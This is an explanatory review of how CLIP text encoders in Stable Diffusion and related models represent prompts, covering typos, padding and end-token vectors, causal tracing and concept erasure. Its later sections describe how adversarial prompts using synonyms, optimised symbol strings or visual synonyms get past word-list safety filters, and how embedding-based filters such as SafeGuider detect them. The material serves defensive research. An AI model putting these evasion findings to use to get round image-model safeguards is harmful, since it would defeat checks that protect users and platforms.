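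Millière then showed that other invented words could evoke images of specific things, such as birds, butterflies and lizards. Some of these words contained fragments of real ones, while others only looked like words of a certain kind. For example, "Woldenbüchel" produced what might be a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town. A human reader would probably guess the same countries from the look of the names. The encoder may also generalise from the form of a word, in which case the exact pieces the tokeniser splits it into matter less.

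Two of Millière's observations favour this second explanation. Invented words whose fragments did not match the tokeniser's boundaries worked just as well as words whose fragments matched them. Several of the words also had the same effect in DALL-E mini, a separate model with a different tokeniser, as in DALL-E 2. Others did not, such as one that produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini.

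Both observations are inconclusive. The tokeniser splits every new word afresh, so one that doesn't follow the old boundaries may still yield suggestive pieces, and a typically Italian ending may itself be a token. Millière shows sample pictures but gives no success rates.

In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) worked more systematically. They tested whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion share people's tendency to match the nonsense word "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. They constructed 324 words from letters with "sharp" sounds, such as "kitaki", and 324 from letters with "round" ones, such as "bodubo". They then scored each word, or the pictures it produced, along the direction in CLIP's vector space that separates adjectives like "spiky" from adjectives like "plump". Both models showed the human pattern. The words contain no obvious fragments of "spiky"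 or "plump", which supports generalisation from form, but being sharp or round is a much vaguer property than being a bird. The test also covers the whole system and, as Alper and Averbuch-Elor say, does not separate tokenisation from the later layers.

Both explanations place the knowledge in the encoder, since "apo" is only a number until the encoder has learned a vector for it. They differ on whether it matters where the tokeniser splits a word. A test would keep the spelling the same and change only the split. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) used such a control for language models. The tokeniser splits the typo "youneg" into "you" and "neg", so the researchers also forced the correctly spelled "young" into two pieces, "y" and "oung". None of the three studies of invented words includes such a control.

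### Training the encoder to tolerate typos

*Robustness in Both Domains* tackles character changes without altering the tokeniser. Its method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), gives CLIP's text encoder further training so that a misspelt text yields nearly the same vector as the correct one. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The training objective is

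min_θ Σᵢ max_{S′ᵢ} ‖ f_CLIP(Sᵢ) − f_θ(S′ᵢ) ‖², where d(Sᵢ, S′ᵢ) ≤ k

Here f_CLIP is the fixed original encoder and f_θ is the copy being trained. Sᵢ is a caption, S′ᵢ is a misspelt version of it, d is the Levenshtein distance, and k is the number of changes allowed, which was 1 in the main training. Training finds the misspelling that moves the vector furthest (the maximum), then adjusts the encoder to undo that movement (the minimum). Because the target is always the original encoder's vector for the correct text, an existing denoiser can work with the new encoder without retraining.

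The search for bad misspellings samples a fixed number of candidates instead of trying them all. In a trial on a smaller model, this took 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, while a more thorough search took 118 seconds and led to almost the same accuracy. The full training used 80,000 captions.

The researchers also barred misspellings that form another English word, such as "beer" for "bear", because these change the meaning of the prompt. The rule also reduced the loss of accuracy when the system classified ordinary photographs. Accuracy fell from 74.7 to 72.6 per cent with the rule, compared with 65.5 per cent without it.

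For the main test, CLIP had to assign news texts to one of four topics by comparing each text's vector with the vector of a picture for each topic. After the most damaging one-character change that a search could find, accuracy was 44.5 per cent with the original text encoder and 63.3 with LEAF. On unaltered texts the two encoders scored 78.7 and 78.0, so LEAF recovered slightly more than half of the accuracy lost to the typo. (The image encoder in these tests had also been trained for robustness. With the ordinary image encoder, accuracy rose from 44.7 to 60.1.) Training on random misspellings instead of the worst ones brought accuracy to 54.4 per cent, so about half of the gain came simply from showing the encoder typos.

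The results for pictures are more modest. The table gives the average CLIP score between each correct caption and the picture generated from its misspelt version. The captions come from a standard collection.

| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original encoder | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original encoders | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
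| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its original text encoder drew a footballer for a caption about a bear, and a lizard for one about a woman on skis, when two characters in each caption were changed. Pictures made with the LEAF encoder stayed closer to the subject, but they still got worse with each additional changed character.

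After the first character change in a caption, LEAF raised the similarity between the vectors of the correct and misspelt captions from 0.56 to 0.87 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the CLIP score of the pictures rose by less than half a point. This is probably because LEAF trains only the summary vector, while the denoiser also receives the vectors at the positions of the misspelt word.

The misspellings also affected how often Stable Diffusion's image checker flagged a picture as unsafe. With ordinary, correctly spelled captions, it flagged 0.64 per cent of the pictures. With two characters changed, it flagged 2.16 per cent using the original encoder and 0.62 per cent using LEAF. Some of these may be false alarms over distorted pictures, but the misspellings were chosen only to move the vector away from the caption, not towards anything prohibited.

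### How much to blame the tokeniser

LEAF's training changes the text encoder but not the tokeniser, so a misspelt word still splits into the same odd pieces. The failure begins with those pieces, but training the encoder reduces it. This shows that the pieces contain enough information for an encoder to recover much of the meaning, though it does not prove that the encoder was at fault.

Other evidence suggests that the encoder is oversensitive even when no word is split up. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 search queries against about a million video frames, then reworded the queries slightly and compared the rankings. Even adding a full stop at the end changed the results, although CLIP's tokeniser makes it a separate token and leaves the words before it intact. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the rankings more than typos did. An encoder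 with LEAF-style training was among the most stable but was still sensitive to rephrasing.

One could also correct the spelling before tokenisation. That would help with accidental misspellings, but *Robustness in Both Domains* cites earlier work in which attackers easily defeated spelling correctors that protected text classifiers. Truncation, unlike misspelling, has to be fixed at or before the tokeniser, by shortening the prompt or dividing it into chunks, because encoder training cannot recover words that the encoder never received.

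## The text encoder: how its vectors carry a prompt

CLIP's text encoder turns the tokens into 77 vectors, one for each position. It passes information about each word to later positions, including those that hold no word, but not to earlier ones. A safeguard therefore can't remove everything about a dog by deleting only the vector at the "dog" position.

### What each position can contain

The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x has 12 blocks. Each contains a self-attention layer, in which positions exchange information, and a small network that processes each position separately. Self-attention uses the same formula as the denoiser's cross-attention, except that queries, keys and values all come from the text and there is one extra term. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, write it as

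softmax((QKᵀ + M) / √d) V, where Mᵢⱼ = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

M is the causal mask. Position i receives information from position j, and when j comes after i, the mask adds −∞ to the score. This makes the softmax weight exactly zero, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Language models need this mask because they are trained to predict the next word, which must be hidden from them. CLIP's encoder also has the mask, although it was not trained to predict the next word.

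Text transformers usually have a second mask, the padding mask, which keeps information about the text out of the padding positions. CLIP's encoder has no padding mask, as Yu and colleagues point out. Its padding positions therefore draw on the words as any other late position does.

For the prompt "a cat and a dog", the two design choices have these consequences:

| Position | Token | What its vector can reflect |
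|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | nothing from the prompt |
| 1 | a | "a" |
| 2 | cat | "a cat" |
| 3 | and | "a cat and" |
| 4 | a | "a cat and a" |
| 5 | dog | the whole prompt |
| 6 | end token | the whole prompt |
| 7–76 | padding | the whole prompt |

A token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The start token always comes first, so its vector is the same for every prompt. The vector for "cat" is the same in "a cat and a dog" as in "a cat and a tractor", but the vector for "dog" may carry information about "cat". In "a cat and a dog", replacing "cat" can change 75 of the 77 vectors, and replacing "dog" can change 72. The 71 positions after "dog" hold no word of the prompt, but their vectors can draw on all of it.

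Word order therefore limits how CLIP can use context to settle a word's meaning. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" cannot contain anything about the table, because "table" comes later. Information about the two words can be combined only in the vector for "table", in later vectors, or in the denoiser. FLUX relies mainly on the encoder T5, in which information flows in both directions, so its vector for "pool" can also reflect "table". *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLUX may draw a pool table for this prompt, and that a picture generated from the vector for "pool" alone showed a pool table too.

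The vectors also reflect each token's position in the prompt. Spingarn and colleagues recovered the exact position of most of the 230,000 tokens they sampled from the vectors alone, in all three encoders they tested.

The causal mask settles what a vector cannot contain. What it does contain depends on the trained weights, and finding that out takes experiments.

### Which vectors a picture needs

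Yu and colleagues blocked chosen positions in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and looked at the images the denoiser produced from the rest. In "A photo of dog", the start token is at position 0, the words are at positions 1 to 4, and the end token is at position 5. The start token was the only position that changed the overall content when blocked on its own. This is surprising because its vector contains no information about the prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that the denoiser came to rely on this vector because it was the same for every caption in training.

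The model still drew a dog with positions 1 to 5 blocked, which removed all the words and the end token, so the padding was enough to produce one. It did not draw a dog with positions 1 to 11 blocked, but it did with positions 40 to 76 blocked. The padding closest to the words therefore seems to matter most. This evidence consists of example pictures, not counts.

Chen and colleagues provide counts, also for version 1.4. They wrote 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", using 17 kinds of animal, and blocked positions by setting their weight in the denoiser's cross-attention to zero. An object detector sorted the pictures. In a check on 400 pictures, it agreed with people on 81 per cent. The column headings use the cat and the dog to stand for all pairs.

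| What the picture shows | Nothing blocked | All five words blocked | "a cat and" blocked | "and a dog" blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both animals, separately | 12.25% | 3.00% | 2.75% | 0.50% |
| A mixture of the two, alone or beside one of them | 20.25% | 17.75% | 9.00% | 4.25% |
| Only the first-named animal | 46.00% | 33.25% | 3.00% | 89.00% |
| Only the second-named animal | 20.00% | 42.00% | 82.00% | 1.75% |
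| Neither | 1.50% | 4.00% | 3.25% | 4.50% |

With all five words blocked, 96 per cent of the pictures still showed at least one of the animals or a mixture of them. The information about the animals cannot have come from the start token, so it came from the end and padding tokens.

In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) tested how much the end token carries by itself. They kept only its vector and replaced all the others with "clean" ones from a prompt made entirely of padding. They used 500 prompts with ten seeds each. In SDXL, pictures from the end token alone had an average CLIP score of 0.30, against 0.34 for the full embedding. In Stable Diffusion 2, the scores were 0.31 and 0.33. For scale, pictures from an all-padding prompt scored 0.10 in another of their tests, on FLUX.

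These numbers probably overstate the end token's importance, because the CLIP score compares a picture with CLIP's summary of the text, which comes from the end token.

Toker and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL make almost no use of the padding. Replacing only the padding with clean vectors hardly changed the pictures, and pictures made from the original padding vectors alone had little to do with the prompt. They conclude that a denoiser ignores the padding if the text encoder was frozen during training. In two models with a trained encoder, however, the padding carried a good deal of meaning.

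Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't fit this rule. Its encoder was also frozen, yet Yu and colleagues generated a dog from the padding alone. Toker and colleagues did not test version 1.x. The choice of padding token probably explains the exception. Version 1.x pads a prompt with copies of the end token, where CLIP learned to summarise captions, so the encoder may well produce dozens of further summaries. A different padding token would not have this effect.

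### Lost animals and misplaced colours

Without any blocking, only 12.25 per cent of the pictures in Chen and colleagues' experiment showed both animals separately. When only one appeared, it was usually the one named first, which appeared alone in 46 per cent of pictures, compared with 20 per cent for the second. When the order was reversed and the seeds kept the same, the animal now named first appeared alone in 47 per cent and the other in 21.75 per cent. In one of the orders tested with three animals, the first appeared alone in 24.7 per cent of pictures, the second in 14.4 per cent and the third in 4.8 per cent, and no picture showed all three.

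Chen and colleagues blame the causal mask, which in "a cat and a dog" lets the vector for "dog" take in information about the cat but not the reverse. They tested this by replacing that "dog" vector with the one from "a photo of a dog", where no cat precedes it. The share of pictures with only the second animal rose from 20 to 30.25 per cent, so the cat information in the "dog" vector is part of the cause. However, the first animal still appeared alone more often, in 44 per cent of pictures, and the share with both animals fell to 7 per cent.

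They also argue that the earliest words accumulate the most information, since every later position can draw on them. Their own results give reason to doubt this for the end and padding tokens. When all five words were blocked, only those tokens could supply the animals, and the second-named animal appeared alone more often than the first (42 against 33.25 per cent). The first animal's advantage therefore seems to come from the word vectors.

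A gentler method from the same paper adjusts the later animal's vector to make it less like the earlier animal's vector and more like its own "pure" version. In a separate run of 400 prompts, the first animal appeared alone 2.65 times as often as the second without the adjustment, and 1.39 times as often with it. But the share of pictures with both animals rose only from 14.5 to 15 per cent. Attend-and-Excite, which instead adjusts the latent during denoising, raised it to 34 per cent.

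The order effect persists in newer models. *TIE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined the CLIP encoders of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It distinguishes concept loss, where an object or attribute goes missing, from concept confusion, where an attribute ends up on the wrong object or two objects merge. In 220 pictures that contained both requested objects, the later object's attribute was missing or wrong much more often than the earlier object's.

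To find out what makes a vector vulnerable, they measured how evenly its d numbers share the total size:

pⱼ = |cⱼ| / Σₖ |cₖ|,  H = −(1 / log d) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

This quantity, the token entropy, is 1 if all the numbers are equally large and 0 if only one differs from zero. Concepts that went missing or came out wrong tended to have higher entropy, and so did concepts named later in the prompt. Nouns that occurred in both positions also had higher entropy in the later one. In SDXL's larger encoder, this difference averaged 0.0033, which is tiny but very consistent.

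So far this is only a correlation. But CLIP's vectors all lean towards one common direction, more strongly when entropy is high (the correlation is 0.88), and this lean can be changed to test its effect. Rotating the vectors of the requested concepts towards the common direction raised the rate of concept loss from 27.3 to 35.7 per cent, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3. Equally large changes in random directions made almost no difference. A concept is therefore more likely to be lost when its vector resembles all the others. Since entropy differs so little between early and late positions, this may explain only part of the order effect.

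For two unusual combinations, "black sheep" and "blue apple", the colour word's own vector was not enough to produce the colour. Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, encoded "black sheep" and plain "sheep" and swapped vectors between the two before Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the picture, always keeping the vector for "black". When only the "sheep" vector came from the colourless prompt, the picture still showed the colour. When the end and padding vectors came from that prompt instead, the picture looked more realistic but the sheep was no longer black. "Blue apple" gave the same result.

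Other examples in the paper are less clear-cut. The colours of a "green car" and a "red cat" remained when the end and padding vectors were swapped, and disappeared only when the noun's vector was colourless too. Colour therefore seems to reach the picture partly through the noun and partly through the end and padding tokens. The early padding positions again mattered most. The colour came out properly when the end token and the first 23 padding tokens carried it, but was faint or absent when only later padding tokens did.

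Zhuang and colleagues also propose an explanation for why colours leak from one object to another. For a prompt with a bird and a car, the attention maps of the two words did not overlap, but the maps of the padding tokens covered both objects. They infer that the padding vectors blend the two objects and so carry each colour to the wrong one. The evidence is observational and comes from selected pictures, and the explanation can hold only for models that use the padding.

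Their repair leaves the padding alone and changes the vector of each noun:

ĉ = c + α·v⁺ − β·v⁻

For the banana in "a blue banana and a red cup", v⁺ is the difference that "blue" makes to a noun's vector and v⁻ the difference that "red" makes. The method estimates both from similar objects, because CLIP's vector for "blue banana" is itself unreliable. The strengths α and β depend on how far the padding vectors are from the end token's vector. People judged 2,400 pictures made with and without the method. With it, the share of correct colours rose from 59.1 to 74 per cent, while the share of requested objects that appeared rose only from 65.8 to 68.6 per cent. Because the method changes the nouns' vectors, its success does not confirm that the padding caused the errors.

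The vectors of the words themselves seem to mix little. Kaplan and colleagues tested 15,950 pairs of items from ordinary prompts, mainly in FLUX. They generated a picture from the vectors of one item alone, and a vision-language model checked whether it showed the other. In 89 per cent of cases, it found no sign of the other item. For example, the picture generated from the "dog" vector in "a green dog" showed nothing green. The percentage may not carry over to Stable Diffusion 1.x, because its CLIP encoder has a causal mask and a summary token, and FLUX's T5 encoder has neither.

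### Where the encoder combines the words

The same study shows how an encoder handles a word that the tokeniser has split. T5's tokeniser divides "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". Only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican by itself, and the other two were not needed. Across the prompts, removing such redundant vectors even reduced the share of failed pictures from 16.5 to 13 per cent. In CLIP, only the last piece can draw on the whole word, because the causal mask prevents each piece from drawing on later ones.

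*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* identified that last piece as decisive. In this study, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. For a caption such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model draws the picture normally, and the researchers store the output of every layer.
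2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears from the picture.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy the output of a single layer from the clean run. In the text encoder, they do this at one token position at a time.

If the style comes back in the third run, the restored part carries enough information to produce it. Basu and colleagues measured the recovery by scoring the restored and corrupted pictures against the original caption with CLIP and taking the difference. They used 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions.

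In the text encoder, Basu and colleagues found only one decisive location, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in this example). Restoring any other layer failed to bring back the caption's content. The result was the same for all four kinds of content, and for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger encoder. But in the denoiser they found many locations, which varied with the kind of content. The finding of a single location in the encoder depends on a threshold for the CLIP score, which they set using people's judgements of ten prompts for each kind of content.

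Tracing may favour the first layer simply because early repairs have more blocks left to spread through. A repair in the first block can spread to the end token and padding tokens through 11 later blocks, while a repair in the eighth block has only four left.

The 2026 analysis by Hong and colleagues makes it unlikely that this is the full explanation. They stopped the encoder from drawing on an attribute word in one self-attention layer but not in the others. Doing this in the first layer raised the rate of concept loss by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point in a middle layer. If the layers were interchangeable, the later ones would have made up for the first. The size of the change to the text embedding doesn't explain the result either, because blocking words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer changed the embedding 8.4 times as much but raised concept loss by only 1.5 points.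 The first layer seems to have a special role in joining a word to its neighbours.

Attention weights in that layer are a poorer guide to which adjective belongs to which noun. When Hong and colleagues allowed for the distance between the words, the weights separated right pairs from wrong ones with scores of between 0.62 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Without that correction, the scores were 0.98 and 0.97 in the two encoders, mostly because an adjective is usually right next to its noun.

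Basu and colleagues used their finding to edit the encoder. They recalculated one matrix W in the first self-attention layer by minimising

Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

Here kᵢ is the matrix's input for the phrase to be erased, vᵢ is the output for a substitute phrase, and W′ is the original matrix. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the new matrix close to the original. The calculation takes less than a second. The edit removed styles and objects from the pictures when applied to the first self-attention layer, but not to any of the other 11. In this encoder, tracing identified a good place to edit, unlike in the language models that Hase and colleagues studied.

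### What remains when a word's vector is gone

Removing a word's vector from the finished embedding may not remove the word's effect, which matters for safeguards. *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the prompt "a man without glasses". Stable Diffusion tends to draw the glasses anyway. An object detector gave them a score of 0.819 over 1,000 pictures, compared with 0.122 for "a face without glasses". The training data also contributes to this, since many training pictures of men show glasses that the captions don't mention.

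Li and colleagues first set the vector for "glasses" to zero, and the man still wore glasses. He also wore them when they restored that vector and set all the end and padding vectors to zero instead. The glasses disappeared only when they set all of these vectors to zero, which also changed other parts of the picture. Either the word's own vector or the end and padding vectors were enough to produce the glasses. This is the clearest demonstration that a word can still affect the picture after its own vector is removed, but it is based on only a few pictures.

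Deleting some of the padding would not help much either, because the vectors repeat one another. In a test on 100 pictures, Li and colleagues rebuilt all the end and padding vectors of each prompt from an average of about eight basic patterns, and the pictures hardly changed. Their method therefore combines the "glasses" vector and all the end and padding vectors into a single matrix. It splits the matrix into patterns, each with a strength σ, and replaces σ with σ·e^(−σ). This reduces a strength of 5 to 0.03, but a strength of 0.1 only to 0.09. Since the strong patterns may also contain parts of the man, a second step adjusts the embedding during generation to protect the rest of the picture.

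In the animal experiment, the second-named animal still appeared in about 63 per cent of pictures when all five words were blocked, either alone, with the other animal or in a mixture. When only "and a dog" was blocked, leaving the cat's vector intact, the dog appeared in 6.5 per cent. The information left in the end and padding tokens thus has a strong effect only when no other object's vector is intact to compete with it. Blocking "a cat and" left traces of the cat in 14.75 per cent of pictures. The causal mask would explain this higher figure, because the "dog" vector can carry some information about the cat but not vice versa. These small percentages are only approximate, because the detector is right about 81 per cent of the time.

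Even 6.5 per cent is high for a safeguard, because if every prompt had that chance of succeeding with each picture, about half would succeed at least once in ten pictures.

Replacing a vector may work better than deleting it. Yu and colleagues replaced the "dog" vector in "A photo of dog" with a "cat" vector and got a cat in the same place, with the same background, even though the end and padding vectors still came from the dog prompt. This evidence is also a set of examples.

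Swapping vectors between "black sheep" and "sheep" also gives direct evidence, because the colour came through without help from the noun and disappeared while the vector for "black" remained. The end-token scores in *Padding Tone* are less direct evidence, because they show that one vector can produce a picture that broadly fits the prompt, but not that a particular deleted object comes back. The overlapping attention maps in *Magnet* and the tracing results only suggest how a word's influence might spread. Prohibited concepts should behave similarly, because the causal mask works the same way whatever the words mean, but all of these experiments used harmless content.

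A safeguard that corrects the text embedding therefore has to deal with the offending word, the end token and, in version 1.x, the padding. An edit inside the encoder has the advantage of acting in the first layer, before most of the mixing, so it also changes what later reaches the end and padding tokens.

But such an edit depends on the words it was designed for. After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry Night painting", which shares no token with the painter's name, still produced that style. They also edited the encoder to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced pictures that included the tower.

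## When harmless wording encodes an unwanted concept

A prompt filter that blocked Van Gogh's name would let "Starry Night painting" through as well. The usual explanation for such failures centres on the text encoder:

1. The picture depends on the prompt only through the text embedding.
2. Prompts with different wording can have similar embeddings.
3. A word-based filter judges the wording.
4. So the filter can approve a prompt whose embedding carries a prohibited concept.

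### What counts as a similar embedding

The first premise is true of Stable Diffusion by design, because the denoiser receives the text only as an embedding. Two prompts with identical embeddings would give the same picture from the same seed. In practice, different prompts have embeddings that are at best similar, so the argument holds only if similar embeddings also give similar pictures, which depends on what "similar" means.

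One option is to compare only the summary vectors at the end token. This ignores the other 76 vectors, which the denoiser also reads.

The other option is to join all 77 vectors into one long list and take the cosine of two such lists. The result is a weighted sum of the cosines at each position:

cos(A, B) = Σᵢ wᵢ cos(aᵢ, bᵢ), with wᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖ / (‖A‖‖B‖)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the vectors at position i in the embeddings A and B. If all the vectors are equally long, each position has a weight of 1/77. Most positions in a short prompt hold padding, so a single word has little effect on the cosine. Yu and colleagues turned a dog into a cat by replacing one vector. Even if the "dog" and "cat" vectors had been at right angles, the cosine between the two embeddings would have been 76/77, or about 0.99. Two embeddings can therefore have a cosine this high even when their subjects are completely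 different.

A word list can fail when the wording changes. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested one on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. It classified 89.5 per cent of all prompts correctly when the unsafe prompts contained the listed words. When synonyms replaced those words, accuracy fell to 48.2 per cent, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 49.4 per cent when a search program replaced the unsafe words with text chosen to keep the prompt's embedding nearly the same.

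But some filters interpret a prompt's wording instead of checking it against a word list. When Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge the same prompts, it scored 74.6 per cent on the original wording, 75.7 per cent on the synonyms and 86.2 per cent on the text from the search program. The explanation therefore fits word lists well and filters that interpret the wording less well.

### Objects that are easy to swap in one direction only

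*Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) reports large differences between how easily a swan can be turned into a horse and a horse into a swan. Similarity between embeddings cannot explain these differences alone, because the cosine of two vectors is the same in either order.

One experiment used 100 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, such as "a swan swimming in a lake" and "a horse swimming in a lake". For each pair, a search program added five tokens to the first sentence to move its embedding, measured over all 77 vectors, away from the original and towards the second sentence. The search ran ten times per pair, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated five pictures each time. An attempt succeeded if most of the five showed the new object instead of the old one. A vision-language model classified the pictures, and it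 agreed with people on 86 per cent of a sample.

Overall, 26.4 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The table shows some of the pairs.

| Scene | Change | Success | Reverse change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a lake | horse to swan | 90% | swan to horse | 0% |
| In the sky at sunset | plane to hot air balloon | 80% | balloon to plane | 0% |
| Dancing in the rain | human to robot | 60% | robot to human | 0% |
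| In an aquarium | fish to turtle | 90% | turtle to fish | 0% |
| Reading in a library | man to woman | 70% | woman to man | 50% |

Shahgir and colleagues looked for a property of the model that would predict these rates without an attack. They first tried how natural the two sentences were according to a language model, which had almost no correlation with success (0.05). A better predictor came from leaving the noun blank, as in "a ___ swimming in a lake", with a padding token in the gap. The model then draws whatever it favours for that scene; in an aquarium, it favours turtles over fish. If B is the embedding of the sentence with the blank, S that of the original sentence and T that of the target, the predictor is

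Δ = d(T, B) − d(S, B)

where d is the cosine distance. A negative value means that the target is closer than the original object to the model's default. (The paper's printed formula uses cosine similarities, which would reverse the sign, but its explanation and results fit distances.) The average success rate was 40 per cent when Δ was negative and 12 per cent when it was positive.

Whether the model could draw the target also mattered. Shahgir and colleagues generated 64 pictures from each target sentence with nothing added, and called the target easy if at least 90 per cent were correct. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs made automatically from photo captions, and also ran the 100 handwritten pairs on version 1.4.

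| Target sentence | Target closer to the default? | 100 pairs, SD 2.1 | 1,000 pairs, SD 2.1 | 100 pairs, SD 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 60.0% | 34.9% | 55.3% |
| Easy | No | 17.1% | 21.3% | 25.0% |
| Hard | Yes | 17.4% | 12.9% | 11.9% |
| Hard | No | 4.7% | 8.7% | 6.2% |

The pattern is the same in all three columns, though weaker for the automatic pairs, some of which hardly differ visually. Δ predicts success only roughly for a single pair. Its correlation with success is −0.39, so it accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation.

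The predictor is computed entirely from the encoder's output, but this does not show that the asymmetry arises in the encoder. The search may get closer to the target embedding in one direction than in the other, or the denoiser may need weaker conditioning to draw what it draws by default. Comparing how close the altered embeddings came to the target in each direction would help to decide between these explanations.

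The added tokens that worked on version 2.1 failed on version 1.4, and vice versa. This would be expected if their effect depends on how a particular encoder represents text, although the two versions also have different denoisers.

The wording was not always harmless either, because the added text often named the target or a synonym for it. The text that replaced a human with a robot included "robot", and the text that replaced a backpack with a cabin included "cottages". When Shahgir and colleagues barred the word "castle", the search found "palace" and "chateau". A filter that knew synonyms would have caught many of these prompts, so the experiment is better evidence of which objects displace others than of hidden meanings.

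### SafeGuider: a filter that reads the end token

If the embedding carries the unwanted concept, a safeguard could look for it there. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) built such a safeguard around the end token. They first found that the end token attended to the other tokens more than any other token did in every prompt of two collections, one harmless and one adversarial, which is unsurprising given the causal mask. They also report that attention shifts towards meaningful words in the later layers, but the share of attention on those words rose only from 81.3 to 82.1 per cent for harmless prompts and from 74.7 to 75.2 per cent for adversarial ones.

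Their next result matters more. They collected end-token vectors for ordinary captions, for prompts that replace explicit words with less obvious ones, and for prompts with injected symbols, meaning strings of odd tokens that a program has optimised. To compare the groups they used the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ come from one group, y and y′ from the other, and the kernel k measures how alike two vectors are. The distance is zero if the groups have the same distribution, and it grows as members of one group resemble each other more than they resemble the other group. Between captions and prompts with substituted words it was 0.496. Between captions and prompts with injected symbols it was 0.993.

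That figure doesn't mean that 99.3 per cent of the prompts can be told apart. Its size depends on the kernel, which Qi and colleagues do not name, and it compares whole groups. To judge single prompts, they trained a classifier, a small three-layer network that turns the 768 numbers of the end-token vector into a safety score p between 0 and 1. They had 19,860 prompts, of which 9,275 were harmless, and used about 80 per cent for training. The training minimises

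L = −(1/N₊) Σ log pᵢ − (1/N₋) Σ log(1 − pᵢ)

with the first sum over the N₊ harmless prompts and the second over the N₋ adversarial ones. Because each sum is an average, neither group dominates through its size.

A prompt with a score above 0.5 goes to the denoiser unchanged. If the score is lower, SafeGuider deletes tokens from the prompt instead of refusing it. It removes each token in turn to measure how much the score improves, then searches through combinations of deletions, keeping the six best in each round. The new version must score at least 0.8, and its end-token vector must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original's. If clocks were banned, "a clock on a wall" might become "on a wall". Since the encoder processes the shortened prompt afresh, no trace of the deleted word remains in the end or padding tokens.

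Qi and colleagues compared SafeGuider with other prompt filters on collections of prompts not used in its training. The unsafe prompts were all meant to produce sexual images. In the collection where SafeGuider did worst on Stable Diffusion 1.4, its classifier passed 5.48 per cent of the unsafe prompts as safe. For the same collection, this attack success rate was 5.37 per cent on version 2.1 and 6.44 per cent on FLUX.1.

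| Filter | Substituted words: passed | Injected symbols: passed | Harmless captions: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.00% | 70.18% | 1.00% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.00% | 35.32% | 0.15% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.00% | 14.68% | 35.13% |
| GuardT2I | 25.46% | 11.01% | 47.66% |
| SafeGuider | 5.48% | 0.46% | 0.15% |

The two commercial services rarely flagged harmless captions but missed most of the prompts with substituted words. The two open filters caught more of these prompts but also raised many false alarms. SafeGuider did well at both catching the prompts and avoiding false alarms.

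However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of checking embeddings instead of wording. SafeGuider was trained on thousands of adversarial prompts for image models, whereas a general moderation service checks whether text is offensive, and many of these prompts are not. GuardT2I also starts from the embedding, but translates it back into words. A fairer test would train a text classifier on the same prompts as SafeGuider.

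SafeGuider can also catch a prompt and still produce an unwanted picture, because it draws something from a softened version of the prompt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested it independently on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted pictures with nudity instead of prompts caught. For one collection of prompts with injected symbols, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 94 to 22 per cent. Qi and colleagues' classifier had missed practically none of the sexual prompts in that collection, so most of the remaining pictures with nudity probably came from prompts that SafeGuider had caught and softened, and refusing those prompts would have been safer. The share was higher, at 37 per cent, for visual synonyms, which are natural phrases with an innocent meaning whose pictures look like prohibited ones.

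### What a working detector shows

A small network can sort these prompts by their end-token vectors, so the information needed to refuse them was available before the denoiser ran. The encoder's output still represented the unwanted concept, and the failure was in the word-list filter, which approved the prompts because it checked only their wording.

The information in the embedding was also in the text, because the encoder computes its vectors from the tokens by a fixed rule. The encoder interprets the text, and the denoiser works from that interpretation. Alibaba's *InGuard* (2026) objects to outside filters mainly because they miss this interpretation, calling them "blind to the model's own representations". Its classifier uses the image model's own text embedding to grade prompts as unsafe, risky or benign, in five recent open models. The system also checks the latent midway through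 denoising to catch what the embedding stages miss.

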